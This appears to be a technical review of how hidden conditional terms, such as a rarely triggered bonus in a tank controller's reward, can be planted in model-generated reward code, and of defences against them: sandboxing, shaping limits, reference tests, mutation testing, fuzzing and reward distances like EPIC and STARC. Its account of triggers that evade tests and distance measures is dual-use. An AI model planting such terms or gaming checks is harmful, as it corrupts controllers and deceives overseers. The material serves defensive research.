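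Reuse lets a term outlast the session that produced it. In the system built by Liu, Wang and colleagues, a module stays in the pool if its candidate scored well enough. If two candidates have modules with the same name, the pool keeps the one from the better candidate. A module for a rare state could therefore stay because the rest of its candidate worked well. The system estimates each module's contribution by correlating its value with performance during training, and a module that is almost always zero would probably get a low weight. But the selection rule also favors modules that the system has rarely chosen, so such a module gets more chances to be selected. Going back to an earlier pool after a bad round restores every module that was in it.

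If teams begin to share these pools, a term could spread beyond the team that produced it. Robot makers already run something similar for movements. Jena and colleagues describe an online store where owners of Unitree robots download ready-made motions, and they list tracing where such skills come from and verifying that they are safe as open problems.

No published experiment appears to have planted a hidden term by any of these routes and measured whether it survived a reward-generation loop. The results for robots and coding agents make it plausible that a model could be led to write such a term. For the term to change what a controller learns, it would have to exceed the action gap, and training would have to visit the trigger condition often enough. An attack on reward code can therefore fail in more ways than an attack on code that a robot runs directly.

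### Restricting what the model may write

Several of these systems check generated code before using it. Wang and colleagues ran their generated code in a sandbox that allowed only basic operations such as `abs`, `min`, `max` and the math library. They also tested each function on dummy inputs, and if one failed, the model got the error message and up to three more tries. Such a sandbox helps protect the training machine, for example by blocking functions that open files, but it does not restrict what the code rewards. The tank's hidden branch needs three comparisons and an addition, which any useful sandbox has to allow.

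A sandbox is relevant if it also limits what the function can read. The tank's specified reward doesn't depend on the maintenance flag, so the training program could leave the flag out of the function's inputs, and no generated code could then refer to it. Wang and colleagues found no measurable loss in performance on DoorKey when they removed the event descriptions, so fewer inputs need not mean worse controllers. Leaving out a variable won't work where the specification needs it or where the code could infer it from other variables. For instance, the tank's pump might draw no power during maintenance, which would let the code infer the flag from the power draw.

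A stronger restriction is to let the model supply only a potential function Φ. The training program computes γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) and adds it to a human-written reward. By the shaping theorem, Φ cannot change the set of optimal policies as long as it depends only on the state and the program sets it to zero wherever an episode ends.

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, tested this with a small model that picks which of two images is closer to the goal. A network trained on those choices provides the potential. They kept the potential below 0.9 so that reaching the goal, which earns a reward of 1 but gives up the potential, always brings a positive reward overall. On seven simulated robot-arm tasks, the model chose correctly between 48% and 75% of the time, while always choosing the same image would score 49.5%.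 The potentials still sped up learning compared with the goal reward alone, though only slightly in the two tasks where the choices were no better than chance. A comparison method that used a model's choices directly as a reward interfered with learning on three of the five tasks in the main comparison.

Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model with a simulated judge that was always wrong. Controllers learned more slowly at first than with no shaping, but they still learned to open the door. A defender wants a compromised component to fail this way, so that its bad advice slows training but does not change the goal.

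Under this restriction, people still have to write the parts of the reward that a potential can't express, such as penalties for using the pump or changing commands abruptly. For tasks with a clear goal, such as an open door, those parts take one line. For a power grid, where the reward has to balance overloads against costs, they are most of the work, and the people who write them can make the same mistakes as before. The guarantee also covers only the best policy, so a potential can still slow learning. In the tank example, a potential of 1 delayed the controller's switch to draining by 11 sweeps, and a potential of 0.1 would have delayed it by only two. Capping the size of the potential therefore also limits the damage from short training.

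Capping ordinary terms gives a weaker guarantee but more freedom. The training program can compute the specified reward, then add the generated terms after clipping their sum to between −b and b. By the earlier argument that bounded the effect of a bonus, the added terms can lower the best policy's intended return by at most 2b/(1 − γ). To keep that loss under 1% of the tank's return of 10, b has to be 0.005 or less. Terms that small couldn't change what the tank's controller does at high level, but they may not speed up learning, and weak bonuses were one of the faults in the audit. For their running tasks, Wang and colleagues told the model to keep bonuses below 10% of a typical episode's return, which would allow a loss of up to 20% if the terms could also be negative. A cap doesn't help if the model writes the entire reward, because the code could then leave out a penalty.

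Logs make a hidden term traceable, though they don't prevent it. Wang and colleagues published their prompts, the models' replies, the generated functions and the results of the validity checks. With these records, a reviewer who finds an odd branch can see which round introduced it and what text the model had been given by then. The rejected candidates may be useful too. If one of 16 functions reads the maintenance flag and the other 15 don't, that function is worth inspecting. The comparison fails if the cause lies in the shared prompt or the model's weights, so it would be better to include candidates from a different model and a separately written description. None of the work discussed here did this.

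### Is generated reward code safe because people can read it?

Supporters of these systems often point out that the output is ordinary code. Ma, Liang and colleagues wanted a method "compatible with human oversight", and Cardenoso and Caarls describe several of the systems as producing human-readable code. This readability does help, since a reward model stored as a neural network can't be checked line by line. Anyone who reads the tank's reward code alongside the specification will see the extra branch. A branch for a state that occurs once in 1,000 episodes is as visible in the code as any other, so a reader can find it even if the state never comes up in testing.

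But people may not read the code, even though it is readable. Eureka's loop has no step in which a person reviews it. In systems that do involve people, such as Text2Reward, they mostly comment on how the robot moves. These methods are attractive mainly because they save expert time, and a team that adopted one for that reason may be reluctant to spend the saved time on review. The selected function also has the best score of perhaps 400 candidates, which makes it look as though it has already passed a test.

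Reviewers also have less information for judging a model's reward code than a colleague's. Ma, Liang and colleagues found that most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the expert rewards they outperformed, and that the correlation was lower on harder tasks. They reasonably interpreted this as a sign of novelty. Unfamiliar terms are therefore normal, so a reviewer can't treat a term as suspicious just because it is unfamiliar. A reviewer can ask an engineer what a strange condition was for. A model will also give an explanation if asked, but the explanation may not reflect what produced the code.

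Readability makes review possible, but safety depends on someone doing the review with the right material. For the tank, the reviewer needs the specification and about a dozen lines of code. For a function built from a module pool, the reviewer also needs the code of every module, the weights from that round, and the simulator source that defines the variables. The module descriptions are a poor substitute for the specification because the model that wrote the code also wrote them, and later rounds may change a module's code without updating its description.

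## Reviewing and testing reward code

Code reviewers mostly check that each line does what its author meant. The tank's altered reward code would pass this check because its extra branch reads the right variables, adds 0.05 and returns a number without crashing. Reviewers of reward code must also work out how that number will affect training. For instance, a bonus of 0.02 instead of 0.05 would not have changed the controller's behavior.

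Looking at rewards one at a time is misleading here. Holding at high level scores more than draining even in the correct code, so a reviewer who checks the rewards row by row may suspect the correct code and see nothing odd in the altered code. Booth and colleagues found that experts typically design rewards by weighing each state-action pair separately, and that this leads them to specify the wrong task because training maximizes cumulative reward. Reviewers probably judge rewards the same way.

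### Eight sanity checks

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for reward functions and tried them on 19 papers about driving controllers, ten of which they examined closely. They treat failing any of four checks as a fault in the reward and failing any of the other four as a warning. The last column of the table is an assessment of how each check would handle a hidden term.

| Check | What the reviewer looks for | A failure is | Could it expose a conditional term? |
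|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a way of behaving instead of an outcome | a fault | Yes, if the term is explicit |
| Preference orderings | Two runs that the reward ranks differently from people | a fault | Only if a run meets the trigger condition |
| Indifference points | How much risk the reward accepts | a fault | Only if the risky run meets the trigger condition |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad habits in a trained controller that the reward encourages | a fault | Only if someone watches the controller under the trigger condition |
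| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but that no term measures | a warning | Rarely, since a penalty that applies in most states looks present |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | a warning | Sometimes |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights that the team tuned by watching controllers learn | a warning | No |
| Incomplete description | A missing reward, discount, time step or rule for ending a run | a warning | No, but the other checks need the description |

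The shaping check would catch the tank's bonus, which rewards the act of holding. It would miss the version that gives no bonus but applies the over-limit penalty only when the flag is off, because every term in that version measures an outcome. The check is also hard to apply to papers that mix shaping terms with outcome terms. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe.

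Comparing preferences works on both versions of the hidden term. Knox and colleagues leave out discounting for this check. Without it, in a ten-step run that starts at high level with the flag on, draining at once earns 0.8 + 9 × 1 = 9.8. Holding throughout earns 9.5 under the specified reward and 10 under the altered one, so the altered code ranks the wrong run higher. With the flag off, holding earns 9.5 under both, and the code passes. Knox and colleagues compared a single pair of runs, a crash and a parked car. A reviewer looking for conditional terms would have to repeat the comparison for each value of every variable that the code can read. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns such comparisons into a score for how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences, and warns that the score is misleading if the stated preferences are inaccurate.

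The check on indifference points measures risk tolerance. Let G be the total reward of a run, and let p be the chance of success at which the reward function is indifferent between driving and staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose that a successful trip earns 10, a crash costs 90 and staying parked earns 0. Then p is 0.9, and the reward function favors driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in ten. If some line of the code cuts the crash penalty to 40 in rain, p falls to 0.8 there, but a reviewer who does the sum for dry roads still gets 0.9. Knox and colleagues converted p into kilometers per collision for nine published reward functions. None of the nine required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, and the strictest would approve a controller that crashes 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine came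 from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the published driving rewards. They suspect that the teams noticed and removed any while tuning. That is plausible, but it accounts only for behavior the teams saw.

### Tuning by trial and error

Trial-and-error design means training a controller, watching it, changing the reward and repeating until the result looks right. Knox and colleagues object that this fits the reward to the conditions it was tuned under, and it may not suit others. For example, they suspect that teams usually train the final controller for longer than the ones they used for tuning. Booth and colleagues found that 68% of the 30 experts they studied overfitted the reward to their own choice of algorithm or settings.

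Knox and colleagues seem to accept two uses of trial and error, which are tuning a shaping function that the team keeps separate from the true reward and learning something new about the task. If engineers watching a controller realize that the tank should stay full during maintenance, they should change the specification as well as the code.

Language models now automate this cycle, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods under equal training budgets. One of them, CARD, screens new reward functions by checking that they rank successful recorded runs above failed ones. This automates the preference check, and it too can reveal a hidden term only if the recorded runs include the trigger condition. Further rounds brought diminishing returns in the comparison, probably because later rounds mainly adjust weights and seldom change the code's structure.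 An odd branch in an early winning reward function therefore has a fair chance of remaining in the final version.

The same work tested whether high scores meant good behavior. Of 67 controllers trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and two raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally. A scripted controller that hopped facing backward scored about as well. In a simulated care task, a robot that scored well for scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see on video, and the raters' judgments of task completion correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks but only 0.36 on the care tasks. The raters were two of the researchers, so the correlations are rough, but the failures are easy to recognize.

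### Tests to run before training

Existing tests of reward code mostly check that it runs. Cardenoso and Caarls test each generated function for successful execution and for the shape and type of its output. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing the reward separately before training, and its sample test takes 100 random steps and checks that every reward is a floating-point number. The tank's altered code would pass both tests. If the 100 steps started with the tank at its normal level, the sample test would never reach the branch. Four other tests take more work but check what the code rewards.

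The simplest way to review reward code is to match its terms with the clauses of the specification one by one. The tank's specification has three clauses, and the altered code has a fourth term with no matching clause. In the version with the narrowed penalty, all three terms have a matching clause, so the reviewer has to compare the conditions as well as the names and weights. This method misses faults outside the reward code, such as when the simulator reports a normal level during maintenance.

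Logging each term separately shows what the code does when it runs. Eureka does this already, but an average over all steps hides a rare bonus. A more useful log records how often each term is nonzero, its average over only those steps, and the states where it was active. The tank's bonus then shows up as 0.05, always with the flag on. The logged terms should also add up to the returned reward. In the altered code, the three named terms add up to 0.95 but the function returns 1.00, because the last branch adds its 0.05 after the weighted sum.

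It helps to log the reward again just before it reaches the learner. The textbook lists reward normalization among common bugs because it can hide safety costs or rescale them inconsistently. However, logs don't cover states that training never visits or actions that the controller never tries, and when the code waives a penalty, there is no active term to record.

Branch coverage, a standard measure in software testing, is the share of branches that the tests have run in both directions. Two tests fully cover the altered tank code, one that drains at high level with the flag off and one that holds at high level with the flag on. Full coverage therefore requires the tester to set up the rare state, which random episodes might never reach. The narrowed penalty can be fully covered without that state, by draining and then holding with the flag off both times. A stricter standard requires every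 comparison inside a branch to come out both true and false, so the tests must include one with the flag on. A clip has no branch, so full coverage doesn't guarantee that any test reached its limit. Coverage shows only that a line ran, so the tester still needs to know that the right answer was 0.95.

A plain reference supplies that answer. Someone writes the reward a second time, directly from the specification and without looking at the original code, and a program compares the two:

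```
for state in all_states:
    for action in ["drain", "hold"]:
        coded    = reward(state, action)
        expected = reference(state, action)
        if abs(coded - expected) > 0.000001:
            print(state, action, coded, expected)
```

The tank has three states and two actions, so the loop makes six comparisons. It prints one line: high level, flag on, hold, 1.00, 0.95. It prints the same line for the narrowed penalty. A different author should write the reference function, because one author may make the same mistake in both functions.

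Most controllers read continuous measurements, so a tester can't try every input. Random sampling works for the mistyped temperature limit, where the code is wrong everywhere between 80 and 176 °C, but it works badly for narrow conditions. If a term applies only when an angle falls within one particular degree out of 360, a thousand random samples miss it 6% of the time. If the term requires three such readings at once, only one random sample in 47 million meets the condition. A better search takes the constants in the code and tries values just below, at and just above each one. Each window has two edges, which gives six values per reading and 216 combinations for the three readings, some of which satisfy all three conditions. The search won't find a condition whose constants are in a separate settings file unless the tester collects those too. Code that stores information between steps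 needs whole sequences as inputs.

A list of disagreements between the two functions is more useful than a single average distance, which could hide the one disagreement that matters. The reviewer still has to work out whether each disagreement changes the best policy. Some will turn out to be errors in the specification.

### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing measures how good a set of tests is by planting known faults in a program and counting how many the tests catch. In the two reinforcement learning tools described here, the fault is planted before training, and each test is an environment in which the trained controller runs. Controllers trained on the same correct code differ by chance, so testers have to train one group with the fault and one without it, then compare the groups statistically.

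In *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023) trained 20 controllers for each combination of task, algorithm and fault. They made test environments by changing the physics of the task, such as the mass of CartPole's cart or the gravity in a moon-landing game, until correctly trained controllers began to score differently. Four of their 11 kinds of fault corrupt the reward that the learner receives, and another removes discounting. The table gives the number of test environments in which controllers trained with and without each fault scored significantly differently, summed over three training algorithms.

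| Planted fault | CartPole | Moon landing |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated next state and reward | 12 of 12 | 26 of 26 |
| No discounting | 11 of 12 | 23 of 26 |
| State and reward from the previous step | 4 of 12 | 8 of 26 |
| Random noise added to the reward | 7 of 12 | 1 of 26 |

Two kinds of fault return an unrelated next state and reward, and their results were identical. The number of environments that detect a fault depends heavily on the statistical test. When Tambon and colleagues instead measured the distance between the two groups' score distributions, 11 of the 26 moon-landing environments detected the noise. Missing the noise doesn't always mean the test failed. Noise that averages zero changes neither the expected reward nor the best policy, so the trained controllers may show no difference to detect.

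Thomas and colleagues derived 15 kinds of planted fault from their catalog of real faults and built eight. Three of the 15 concern the reward: a changed discount, a sparser reward and a different reward scale. Of these, they built only the discount fault, because they left out faults that need custom code for every task. They then compared an easy set of tests, made up of the starting conditions that a correctly trained controller handled most comfortably, with a hard set that a network trained to predict failures selected. The easy tests caught the discount fault in 10% to 80% of the pairs of controllers, depending on the task and algorithm, and the hard tests in 20% to 100%. For one algorithm on the moon-landing task, the rates were 10% and 67%.

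Neither team planted a fault that applies only in certain states, and Thomas and colleagues' method would probably discard such a fault. Before scoring any tests, they rerun the controllers on the starting conditions used in training and drop every fault that makes no statistically clear difference there. The tank's bonus affects one episode in 1,000, so their method would most likely treat it as equivalent to correct code.

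A team can plant conditional faults in a copy of its own reward code without any training. For the tank, it could add 0.05 to the reward for each of the six combinations of state and action, one at a time. Comparing the code with a reference catches all six faults. The two tests that cover every branch of the correct code, draining and holding with the flag off, catch only two of the faults. No published study appears to have done this for a real controller, so it is unknown how well such tests work on large reward functions.

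### Fuzzing programs that score language models

The closest tested practice comes from language model training, where the reward code is often a program that rewards a model when it accepts the model's math answer or code. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tested such programs by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to find ones it handles wrongly. Ray wrote a flawed and a strict version of each program, gave both the same generated answers and recorded every case where they disagreed. One flawed math checker took the first number anywhere in the reply as the answer.

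Over ten runs, the flawed versions accepted 83% of the wrong math answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls (structured requests to other software) and 56% of the wrong programs. The strict versions accepted none. Ray also ran a simple search that kept the answers the flawed math checker rewarded. The search's average reward reached 0.967, but the strict checker accepted only 15% of its answers. These rates are for flaws that Ray planted, on small tasks, and the strict versions' perfect scores are only for cases that Ray generated.

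Ray then ran three existing open-source checkers. One accepted 10 of 60 math answers that the strict rules counted as wrong. In all 10, the right number appeared in the text but was not marked as the final answer. Another rejected all 80 faulty tool calls, but it had failed to read any of them.

The same mistake could occur in physical control. Suppose that a test program sets the tank's flag to "true" while the reward code compares it with "on". The hidden branch never runs, the code matches the reference in all six comparisons, and the tester concludes that the code is correct. Counting how often each condition held during the tests would expose the mistake. The basic method of comparing two versions on the same inputs before training also works for controllers, and is as easy for them as for language models.

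The success rates don't carry over to control rewards. Ray's flawed checkers accepted most wrong answers, so a search found one they accepted within two attempts in 94 of 100 math trials. A reward term that applies only in a narrow range of sensor readings is far harder to trigger. Math answers are also either right or wrong, whereas an error in a control reward matters only through its effect on the return. In addition, a fuzzer may generate states that the plant can never reach.

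### How well reviewers find subtle faults

People still have to review reward code, and there is more of it than before. In a survey of software developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of 202 respondents agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with code written by AI agents. Only 2% said such code was generally not challenging to review, and half of the developers required extra human review for high-risk changes. Teams that list reward weights beside ordinary settings may not consider a reward change high-risk. The survey covers opinions and habits, and no published experiment appears to have measured how often people find a planted fault in reward code.

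Language models have become much better reviewers of ordinary code. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that an AI reviewer often missed serious security flaws and commented mainly on style and spelling. *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reported that three AI reviewers caught between 85% and 91% of 1,088 planted bugs. The rate for reward code could well be lower. A security bug eventually makes a program do something visibly wrong, which a reviewer that can run the code may see. The tank's bonus produces a normal-looking number, so a reviewer has to check it against the specification to find the error.

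*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer at OpenAI that was tuned to raise few false alarms, at the expense of missing somewhat more problems. Engineers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. A reviewer tuned this way may pass over a conditional reward, because conditions are so common in reward code that most warnings about them would be false alarms. Written instructions can change this trade-off. For reward code, it seems sensible to ask the reviewer to list every condition that has no matching clause in the specification, since a person can check such a list in minutes.

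Trębacz and colleagues also found that a reviewer caught more critical issues, with fewer false alarms, when it could search the whole repository and run code. For the tank, a reviewer with that access could look up what the flag means in the simulator and run the comparison with a reference. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

Language models also detect reward hacking better when they can compare examples. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested models on 517 records of coding agents' behavior, including some in which the agents cheated on their tasks. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged records one at a time and 63% when it saw several together, on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The records contain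 no reward functions for controllers, and newer models may score higher. But the gain supports comparing several candidate reward functions for the same task, as suggested earlier for generated code.

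## Measuring how far two reward functions differ

Comparing the tank's reward code with a reference printed one line. For a controller that reads continuous measurements, the same comparison could print thousands of lines, and a team with 400 generated candidates can't read 400 lists of that length. A single number measuring how far each candidate is from the reference would let the team sort them before training anything. The average difference in reward doesn't work well for this because it counts harmless differences and understates harmful ones.

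Suppose one engineer gives the tank's flag-on state a potential of 1, and another adds the 0.05 bonus for holding there. The potential lowers the reward for draining by 1 and for holding by 0.1, so the average change over the six combinations of state and action is 0.183. The bonus changes only one of the six rewards, so its average change is 0.0083. The potential's average change is 22 times larger, even though the potential can't change the best policy and the bonus reverses it. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that differences of scale cause similar trouble. Doubling a reward function can change its values a lot without changing how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward and its negative have almost the same values but rank policies in opposite orders.

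### The EPIC distance

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance that ignores both shaping and scale, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It needs a sample of transitions, each made up of a state s, an action a and a next state s′, and it has three steps:

1. Put both reward functions into a canonical form that removes any potential-based shaping. The canonical reward for a transition is R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)], where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A.
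2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two sets of canonical rewards over the sample.
3. Turn the correlation into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for perfect agreement, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

The potentials cancel in the first step. Raising the potential of s by 1 lowers both R(s, a, s′) and the average reward for leaving s by 1, and the formula subtracts that average. The potential of s′ cancels in the same way. The correlation in the second step does not depend on the scale of the rewards.

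Here are the tank's canonical rewards, with the averages taken evenly over all states and actions:

| Level | Flag | Action | Specified code | Altered code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | – | any | 0.0750 | 0.0675 | −0.0075 |
| High | off | drain | 0 | −0.0075 | −0.0075 |
| High | off | hold | 0.0375 | 0.0300 | −0.0075 |
| High | on | drain | 0 | −0.0325 | −0.0325 |
| High | on | hold | 0.0375 | 0.0775 | 0.0400 |

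If the sample contains all six combinations equally often, the correlation is 0.862 and the distance is 0.26. For the potential of 1, the distance is exactly 0.

EPIC can also detect differences that a trained controller wouldn't show. Gleave and colleagues give two reward functions for a small grid that have the same best route when every move succeeds. If the controller sometimes slips, the best route under one of them detours around a penalized square. The EPIC distance between the two functions is 0.27, although a team that trained controllers without slipping might conclude that they were equivalent.

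Gleave and colleagues proved that the distance limits how much return a controller can lose by being optimal for the wrong reward:

intended return lost ≤ 16K‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ measures the size of the intended reward, and K measures how well the sample covers what the two best policies do. If a transition makes up a sixth of the sample but one of those policies is certain to make it at some step, K is at least 6. This happens in a tank run that starts at high level with the flag on, because the altered code's best policy holds at every step. The bound is then more than 200, although the real loss is 0.3 and the best possible return is about 10. The result therefore guarantees that the loss shrinks to zero with the distance if coverage stays fixed, but the bound is too loose to be useful for the tank.

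### A difference in one place

Samples usually come from running a controller, and then the flag-on state is rare. Suppose that in every 1,000 transitions, one holds and one drains with the flag on, and the rest are split evenly between normal level and high level with the flag off. The average difference in reward is then 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005. EPIC falls less sharply, to 0.027, because it shrinks roughly with the square root of the frequency. If the sample never includes the flag-on state, both measures are zero, yet the controller's best action there is still wrong. The guarantee doesn't help, since no finite K covers a transition that the sample leaves out.

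Gleave and colleagues tested a reward function of this kind, which they called Mirage, in a simulated maze where a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. They designed Mirage to defeat their own measure. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives more reward than at the goal. They compared it with two reward functions learned from data, one from examples of the true reward and one from comparisons between runs. The table lists each function's EPIC distance from the true reward, computed with samples from three sources, and the true return of controllers trained on it.

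| Reward function | Random actions | Expert controller | Mixture of both | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.19 |
| Learned from reward examples | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On the expert's transitions, the measured distance from Mirage to the true reward was the same as the distance from the true reward to itself. On random transitions, Mirage measured closer to the true reward than two reward functions that trained good controllers. Only the mixture of expert and random transitions showed that Mirage was a poor match, because the expert's moves got the point around the wall and the random moves then took it away from the goal.

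The wide 95% interval for Mirage's distance in the random sample was a warning sign, though. It ran from 0.003 to 0.035, a width nearly twice the estimate, whereas the intervals for the learned functions were within 1% of their estimates. A few rare transitions with large differences would produce this instability. A reviewer could therefore repeat the calculation on several samples and look at the spread, although if every sample misses the state, the distance will be zero each time.

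### What DARD, STARC and later work change

EPIC's canonical form uses rewards on transitions that can't happen, such as a jump from normal level straight to high level with the flag on. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward function was never trained on such moves, so the rewards it assigns them are arbitrary. The paper's Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) draws next states from a model of the environment instead, so it mostly uses transitions that are possible or nearly so. DARD suits a plant that will behave the same after deployment, but EPIC is the more cautious choice if the plant might change, since a difference on a transition that is impossible today could matter later.

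Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), from Skalse and colleagues, is a family of distances that also removes a second kind of harmless difference. Suppose an action leads to one of two next states with equal probability. A reward of 1 for reaching either state has the same average as a reward of 0 for one and 2 for the other. Every policy therefore has the same expected return under both reward functions, and STARC treats them as equal.

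Skalse and colleagues proved two bounds for every STARC distance. Suppose one reward function gives policy B a higher return than policy A. Switching from A to B then loses at most a constant times the distance under the other reward function, measured as a share of the gap between that function's best and worst returns. For some pair of policies, the loss is also at least another positive constant times the distance. The distance is therefore zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies in the same order. EPIC has neither property in this form. Its upper bound depends on the size of the reward, which a very large potential can inflate while the gap between the best and worst returns stays small. EPIC can also assign a positive distance to two functions that rank every policy identically.

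The altered tank code changes the order of policies, so its STARC distance is above zero if the calculation includes every state. But the constants in the bounds depend on the environment, including how often runs start in each state. If one run in 1,000 starts with the flag on, the loss averaged over runs is tiny, so the lower bound must be tiny too.

In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of random reward functions on small random tasks, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the return lost, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. These functions differed everywhere, so the result is weak evidence of how well the distances work when functions differ in only one state. Estimates on larger tasks can be far off. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between a reward function and a shaped copy of it, although the true distance is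 0. The estimates still ranked the test functions in a sensible order, but a reviewer couldn't use a fixed cutoff.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) deals with samples that contain only a few of the possible transitions. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but a controller that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. If only logged rewards are available, EPIC's averages are missing most of their entries, and shaping no longer cancels. In an eight-state example with 77% of the transitions missing, the canonical reward of one transition, which should have been the same under any shaping, varied with a standard deviation of 7.36.

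The SRRD distance adds four more averages to the formula so that shaping mostly cancels on the transitions in the sample. In tests on two 20-by-20 environments, it identified shaped copies of a reward function from smaller samples than EPIC or DARD needed. This reduces false alarms but doesn't help to find a hidden term, because the comparison uses only transitions that appear in both samples. A reviewer who has the reward code doesn't have this problem, because they can evaluate the code on any transition.

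### Small errors that allow large losses

The failure in the Mirage test is general. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved that a low enough expected error over a data distribution guarantees a small loss of return. They also proved that for any fixed error there are realistic distributions under which a reward model stays within that error and still leads to a large loss, which they call an error-regret mismatch.

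How low is low enough depends on the rarest case. According to Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper, the guarantee holds if the distribution includes every combination of state and action and

average error < (1 − γ)/√2 × (best return − worst return) × p × L

where p is the probability of the rarest combination and L is the share of the gap between the best and worst returns that the team is willing to lose. Take tank runs that start at high level with the flag on, where the best return is 9.8 and the worst is 9.5. Suppose the team wants only to rule out the worst policy, which holds forever, so L is 1. If the rarest combination makes up one transition in 1,000, the average error has to stay below 0.00002. The bonus has an average error of 0.00005, so it is too large for the guarantee even though it looks negligible.

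The second half of the result follows from the same arithmetic. If holding with the flag on is one transition in a million, even a bonus of 1,000 adds only 0.001 to the average error. A better distribution doesn't always help. Suppose the team accepts an average error of up to 0.01, as a fraction of the reward's range, and there are 100 bad policies that each stay in a separate part of the state space. The probabilities of those parts can't add up to more than 1, so at least one part has a probability of 1% or less. A reward model can be completely wrong there and still meet the team's limit.

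A rare conditional term fits this pattern because its effect is large where it applies, but the sample includes few of those states. The tank is a milder case than Mirage. A controller trained on Mirage can go to the bad spot in every run, whereas the tank's controller can't turn the flag on, so the loss is large only for runs that start with it on. The theorem applies equally to planted and learned terms because it concerns only whether a bad reward function exists within the allowed error, not how likely that function is. A person who plants a term can choose a rare place and a harmful direction, while a learned model would have to be wrong in both ways by chance.

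### Choosing the sample

Distances can be computed quickly enough to use early. In a simple simulated task, a quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while Gleave and colleagues estimated that training controllers for the same comparisons would take about four hours. A team could use EPIC to reject code that differs from the reference nearly everywhere, for example because a main term has the wrong sign, or to confirm that an unfamiliar term is only shaping.

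Rejecting generated code because of a moderate distance is riskier, since the distance doesn't measure which function is better. Gleave and colleagues note that EPIC gives an upper bound on lost return but no lower bound, so a reward function can be far from the reference and still train a good controller. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the expert rewards they outperformed.

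A sample can reveal a conditional term only if it includes the trigger condition, and sampling from ordinary runs is inefficient. If one transition in 1,000 has the flag on, a team needs about 3,000 transitions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Setting the state directly covers the whole tank in six transitions. For a larger plant, the reviewer could reuse the inputs chosen for testing the code against a reference, including the values around each constant, in equal numbers for each condition. Transitions from a controller trained on the submitted code are also worth adding, because the EPIC guarantee depends on covering that controller's behavior as well as the reference's. This requires a training run, and in the tank it helps only if some runs start with the flag on.

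Computing a separate EPIC distance for each condition can hide the term. With the flag on, the tank has only two transitions, and both reward functions give holding a higher canonical reward than draining. When both functions rank two points in the same order, their correlation is 1, so the distance is 0. It is safer to canonicalize over the whole sample, put both functions on one scale and list the differences by condition. In the tank's table, every row without the flag differs by the same −0.0075, a constant shift that can't affect the policy, while the two flag-on rows differ by −0.0325 and 0.0400.

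## What a trained policy reveals about its reward

All of those distances compare one reward function with another, so a reviewer needs the reward code to use them. A team that buys or downloads a trained controller may have only the policy. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards that would explain a policy or its behavior. How much it can recover depends on identifiability, which is whether the available evidence singles out one reward function or leaves many possible.

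Suppose an operator finds that a controller drains the tank when its level is high and the maintenance flag is off, but holds when the flag is on. The operator can confirm this by running the controller in that state, but it is harder to show that a reward caused the behavior. Stopping training early on a harmlessly shaped reward can produce the same behavior, and so can a tampered simulator. Even if a reward is the cause, the operator still can't tell whether it is a bonus for holding or a penalty for draining, and the specification might even call for that term.

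A low discount can't explain a controller that treats the two flag settings differently. With a discount below 0.75, holding is the best action under the intended rewards, whatever the flag's value.

### What a single policy rules out

A policy that always takes the best action yields only inequalities. Suppose the reviewer knows the tank's dynamics, the discount and every reward except h, the reward for holding with the flag on. If training found the best policy and that policy holds, then holding forever is worth at least as much as draining:

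h/(1 − 0.9) ≥ 0.8 + 0.9 × 10, so h ≥ 0.98

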